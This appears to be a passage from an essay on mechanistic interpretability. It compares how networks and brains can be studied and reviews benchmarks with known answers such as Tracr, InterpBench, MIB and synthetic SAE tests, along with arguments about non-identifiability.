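Descriptions in ordinary language are much more flexible than a fixed list. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve in *Circuits Updates*, reads out a layer's concepts as tokens from the model's vocabulary. An NLA writes in ordinary language, so it can produce a phrase such as "words that rhyme with 'it'", which is not a token. It can also describe a combination that no one has put into words before, as long as the parts have names.

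Suppose that a feature with no named parts accounts for 30% of the variance in a layer's activations, and that properties people can describe account for the other 70%. A perfect description in plain English would score 0.7, and so would a mediocre description of a layer in which everything has a name. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore doesn't show whether the description missed a nameless feature, missed fine detail or was poorly written. Lad and colleagues had the same difficulty with what suppresses V1 cells.

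The two copies of the model could in principle invent a code for such a feature, since training rewards any text that allows a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. This makes the descriptions easier to trust, but it also means that they mostly convey what ordinary words can express. The researchers encourage this by starting from readable summaries and penalising text that strays too far from normal language.

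An SAE can learn a direction whether or not anyone can label it. Researchers could subtract an NLA's reconstruction from the real activations and train an SAE on the remainder. If a direction recurred there, and altering it changed the model's output, that would be good evidence of a feature the descriptions had missed. Researchers could then study when the feature is active and what it affects, even if they never found a word for it.

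## What can be checked in a network but not in a brain

On an ordinary computer, a researcher can subtract the part of a layer's activations that a description accounts for, alter what remains and rerun the model, which no neuroscientist could do with a brain. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed differences of this kind in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note on why artificial networks seemed much easier to study than brains.

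A researcher can record every unit in a network exactly and return later to the same units, which will not have tired or changed. The researcher also knows the strength of every connection, while a neuroscientist with a complete wiring map would still not know which connections excite and which inhibit. Researchers can easily switch off a unit, set it to a chosen value or rewrite part of the network. Different laboratories can also study the same network, so anyone can check that a particular unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting cell can't record from that cell.

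Image classifiers often repeat the same unit at every position in the picture, so Olah counts only about 1,000 different units in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. Olah also values images that an algorithm builds from noise to excite a unit, because everything in them was added to raise the unit's activation. Walker and colleagues did something similar with a digital twin of real neurons, but Olah doubts that this establishes causes as well in a brain, since the images may include things that excite only the twin. Walker and colleagues tested their images on the real cells, which showed that the whole images worked but not that every part was necessary.

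Training data could be another advantage, though Olah's note does not list it. A developer can keep every text a model learned from, whereas no neuroscientist has a record of everything an animal has seen. Many companies do not publish their training data, so outside researchers often lack this record.

These advantages solve problems of measurement, but researchers still have to choose which inputs to use. For example, the apparent meaning of a BERT unit changed with the collection of sentences, even though every recording was exact.

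### Where networks are no easier

As with pictures, nobody can test every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are almost 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens.

Networks also spread features over many units, as brains do. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the variables of a task after leaving out the individually selective neurons. A network may even hold more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, by giving the features directions that are not quite at right angles. Suppose that a layer has 100 units and its features have random directions. The cosine similarity between two of them is then typically about 1/√100 = 0.1. If 20 features are active at a strength of 1, the other 19 disturb the reading of each one by about

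√19 × 0.1 = 0.44

The interference is nearly half the size of the signal. Better recording would not help, because the interference is part of the activations. Some features may also have no human name.

"Natural" input is harder to define for a language model than for an animal. Animal eyes and brains evolved among natural scenes, and the closest equivalent for a model is its training text. But people also send models prompts unlike anything in that text, including some designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary text is therefore a natural stimulus set for only part of what a model does.

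### Picking out the right network

Some evidence on natural input comes from image-processing networks, which neuroscientists often rank as models of the visual cortex by how well they predict recorded responses. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) compared networks of very different designs with recordings from macaques and found nearly equal scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in every area except V1. This could mean either that the networks were about equally good models or that this ranking method could not distinguish between them.

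Han and colleagues used networks whose designs they knew in place of a brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer as each network processed 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, then tested which of six designs best predicted the responses. One of the six was the correct design, usually trained from a different random start. The correct design predicted them best for most layers, but for several layers in three of the networks a wrong design scored higher. In one case the method matched ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to one that has them. A neuroscientist who got such a result from a brain area might have concluded that the area relies on feedback.

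A second measure compared the overall similarity of two networks' responses instead of predicting single units. It always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes by a small margin.

Han and colleagues then varied the images. They measured how clearly the correct design stood out as

(score of correct design − average score of wrong designs) / (sum of the two)

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, would give 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than textures and noise for every network tested. Photographs from the web did as well as those from ImageNet, and often better, even though the networks were trained on ImageNet, so the images did not have to match the training data closely. The lower values for textures and noise may be partly due to the size of that set, which had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000.

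This supports using natural stimuli to compare whole designs. But Han and colleagues also recommend stimuli made to distinguish particular designs, such as images that test whether distant parts of a picture interact. Rust and Movshon earlier asked for the same kind of control in research on V1.

### A program turned into a network

Jonas and Kording knew how their microprocessor worked, but it was not a neural network. Interpretability researchers have since built neural networks whose workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes software that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

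One program compiled with Tracr calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position in a string. It marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr lists the program's operations and the values each can take, translates each operation into a block of weights, and arranges the blocks in layers. In this network, a feed-forward layer makes the marks and an attention layer averages them. Each variable has its own dimensions. Of the network's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions.

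In the networks Lindner and colleagues built with Tracr, the researcher knows every variable, where it is and which component computes it, and can score a method by how much of this it recovers. Lindner and colleagues did not rank any methods, but others soon used Tracr to test a program that searches for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task.

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions. The fraction network worked as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original kept a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single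 quantity. So the little training used for compression was enough to make the program unreliable for checking explanations of the network.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, so a method may find the circuit only because the network contains little else. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, 85 of them based on Tracr networks.

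Gupta and colleagues train the network using swaps. They run the program on one input but replace one variable with the value it takes for another input. They then make the matching swap in the network and train it to give the same output as the program. Components outside the circuit could still contribute to the output, so the researchers also swap those components' activations and penalise any change this causes in the output. They trained each of the 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test every time on a separate set of inputs.

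Each method ranked the network's connections, and its score was how often a connection in the circuit ranked above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On those 16 networks, a method called ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, clearly beat one that learns which components it can mask. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. A method that estimates effects from gradients in several steps did about as well as ACDC, while a one-step version did poorly.

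How Gupta and colleagues trained their networks may have influenced this ranking. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every swap, and small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not work on large ones, but that does not follow if the training caused the failure.

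The answer key holds only for the kind of input used in training, and each network performs only one task. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

### Shared tasks for ordinary models

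Nobody has a correct account of how an ordinary language model works to check methods against, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The other tasks are arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

To score a circuit, they keep its connections as they are and replace the rest with activations from the paired input, which usually has a different answer. They then calculate

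f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one input's answer to the other's, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. If f is 1, the circuit has the same preference as the whole model. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report the average distance of f from 1.

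Mueller and colleagues also included one small network with a known circuit for the task with names, scored in the same way as InterpBench:

| How the method rates a connection | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swaps it and measures the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimates the effect of a swap from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
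| The same, with average activations instead of swaps | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Estimates the effect of a swap in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Measuring each connection directly gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the known circuit. It may have scored poorly there because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since the method is slow, or because it tests connections one at a time, which can miss joint effects. Still, someone who chose a method by its performance on the known circuit would have rejected the one that did best on GPT-2.

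The first column measures whether a method finds the right connections, and the others measure whether the connections it finds preserve the model's behaviour. The behaviour test uses swaps, so it favours methods that also use swaps.

Which circuit counts as right depends on the choice of paired inputs, much as a tuning curve depends on the choice of stimuli. If the pair swaps Mary and John, the circuit has to rank Mary above John. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank Mary above a name that does not appear in the sentence, which is a different task.

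In a second set of tests, Mueller and colleagues started with a named variable and tested whether methods could find it in the model. For addition, they chose the carry. A person adding 17 and 25 carries 1 to the tens column because the units add up to 12, but has nothing to carry when adding 30 and 47. If a model has a variable for the carry, moving its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

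| Variable, in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Method trained on the variable | Single units | SAE features | Whole layer at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in science questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

The results for the carry were only weak evidence of success, and those for a second model, Gemma 2 2B, were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot find. Engineers designed the microprocessor's adder, but Llama learned to add in training and may not use the carrying method that people learn at school.

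Other researchers soon entered their own methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped locate circuits and that non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables.

### Tests from 2026

The closest recent successor to the microprocessor study is *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026). The researchers tried to recover a circuit of 36 units from an existing simulation of a larval zebrafish, where the circuit helps turn visual motion into swimming. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity. The simulated fish saw gratings drifting past its two eyes in four combinations of directions, and the researchers held one combination back as a test.

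On new data from the three familiar combinations, the best program's error was just over a tenth of that of standard forecasting methods. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth combination. It also got the wiring wrong, because it predicted one group of cells mostly from that group's own past activity instead of from the cells that send it input.

Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a map of which connections exist, but not their strengths. The new program did much better on the fourth combination, and its error in estimating how units affect one another was more than 30 times smaller. The map, not the search, ruled out the earlier program's false connections, but the search did work out from the activity which connections excite and which inhibit. Researchers always have the wiring of an artificial network, which gives them an advantage, but accurate predictions on familiar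 inputs can still mislead them.

Researchers can check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exactly only on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. Three of the four designs reproduced 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. The calculation above shows that the features in this test are crowded, and nobody knows whether features in real models are equally crowded.

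Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made larger and more realistic data for *SynthSAEBench*, with some features related and some much rarer than others. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

Finding the right components is also only part of an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that collections such as InterpBench test whether a method can find a circuit, but not whether it can be used to explain what each part does. The paper uses InterpBench networks to build a test of how well AI agents can explain the parts.

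### Why a known answer may not carry over

Researchers who build a network with a known answer have to decide in advance what form the answer takes. The data for the SAE tests are sums of directions, which is the form an SAE assumes. If a trained model stores some concepts as curves, or in a form nobody has thought of, a perfect score on these tests is weak evidence that a method would find them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the narrower point that a comparison with known features establishes recovery only for the chosen way of generating the data.

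A method that works on a small network may also fail on a language model, because a small network with one task has no other circuits to confuse with the right one, while a language model runs many at once. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method that fails such tests may still work on a language model, because the small gradients in InterpBench and the crowded dimensions in the SAE tests could make those tests harder than the real problem.

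Explanations of a trained network's mechanisms may also have no objective ground truth. Barez and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Arguments from brain imaging and neuroscience

Méloux and colleagues, who compared interpretability to the brain scan of a dead salmon, argue that it often has no single answer to find. They note that brain imaging had problems beyond the salmon. For example, different research groups reached different results from the same data and the same question. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a deeper problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. A model is identifiable if two different explanations, θ and θ′, always predict different observations:

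if θ ≠ θ′, then P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

Otherwise no amount of data of that kind can decide between them.

Suppose two units both copy an input and the output is the larger of the two. If a researcher removes the second unit, the network still works, so the first seems to be the mechanism. Removing only the first makes the second seem to be the mechanism. The same results could also suggest that neither unit matters, since the network works when either is removed alone. Removing both reveals that they back each other up, but a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test, and a function may have three or more backups, which removing pairs would not reveal.

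Non-identifiability also affects how to interpret the later results on MIB. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, succeed even on random networks. A non-linear method that finds more of a named variable may therefore have uncovered something hidden, or it may be flexible enough to fit a variable that the network does not use. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights, although Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar".

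They would give up the search for one true explanation and judge explanations by how well they support prediction and control. This is sensible when the evidence can't distinguish between explanations. In the example of the two units, however, a further experiment does distinguish between them, and such experiments are much easier in a network than in a brain. So the comparison with brain imaging is stronger for analyses that only record a network's activity than for those that intervene on it.

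Hu and colleagues instead take a procedure from neuroscience. Before drawing any conclusion, they want researchers to ask how much it depends on the way they measured the system. Researchers would then ask whether they are studying the right kind of part, whether the system uses the information in it, what role it plays, how the roles fit together and what stays the same under other conditions. The paper does not test whether this procedure leads to better explanations. Its examples of dependence on measurement concern methods and scores more than inputs, but the pairs of names in MIB show that conclusions can also depend on the choice of inputs.

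Animal experiments show why a single intervention can mislead. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain impairs its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one side of the motor cortex recovers quickly after researchers silence that side alone, but not after they silence both, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

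Language models can compensate in a similar way. After researchers remove part of an attention layer, later components sometimes make up for some of the loss, and how much depends on the input. In this respect a trained network is more like a brain than like the 6502. But in a network, researchers can record which components compensated, block them and run the same input again.
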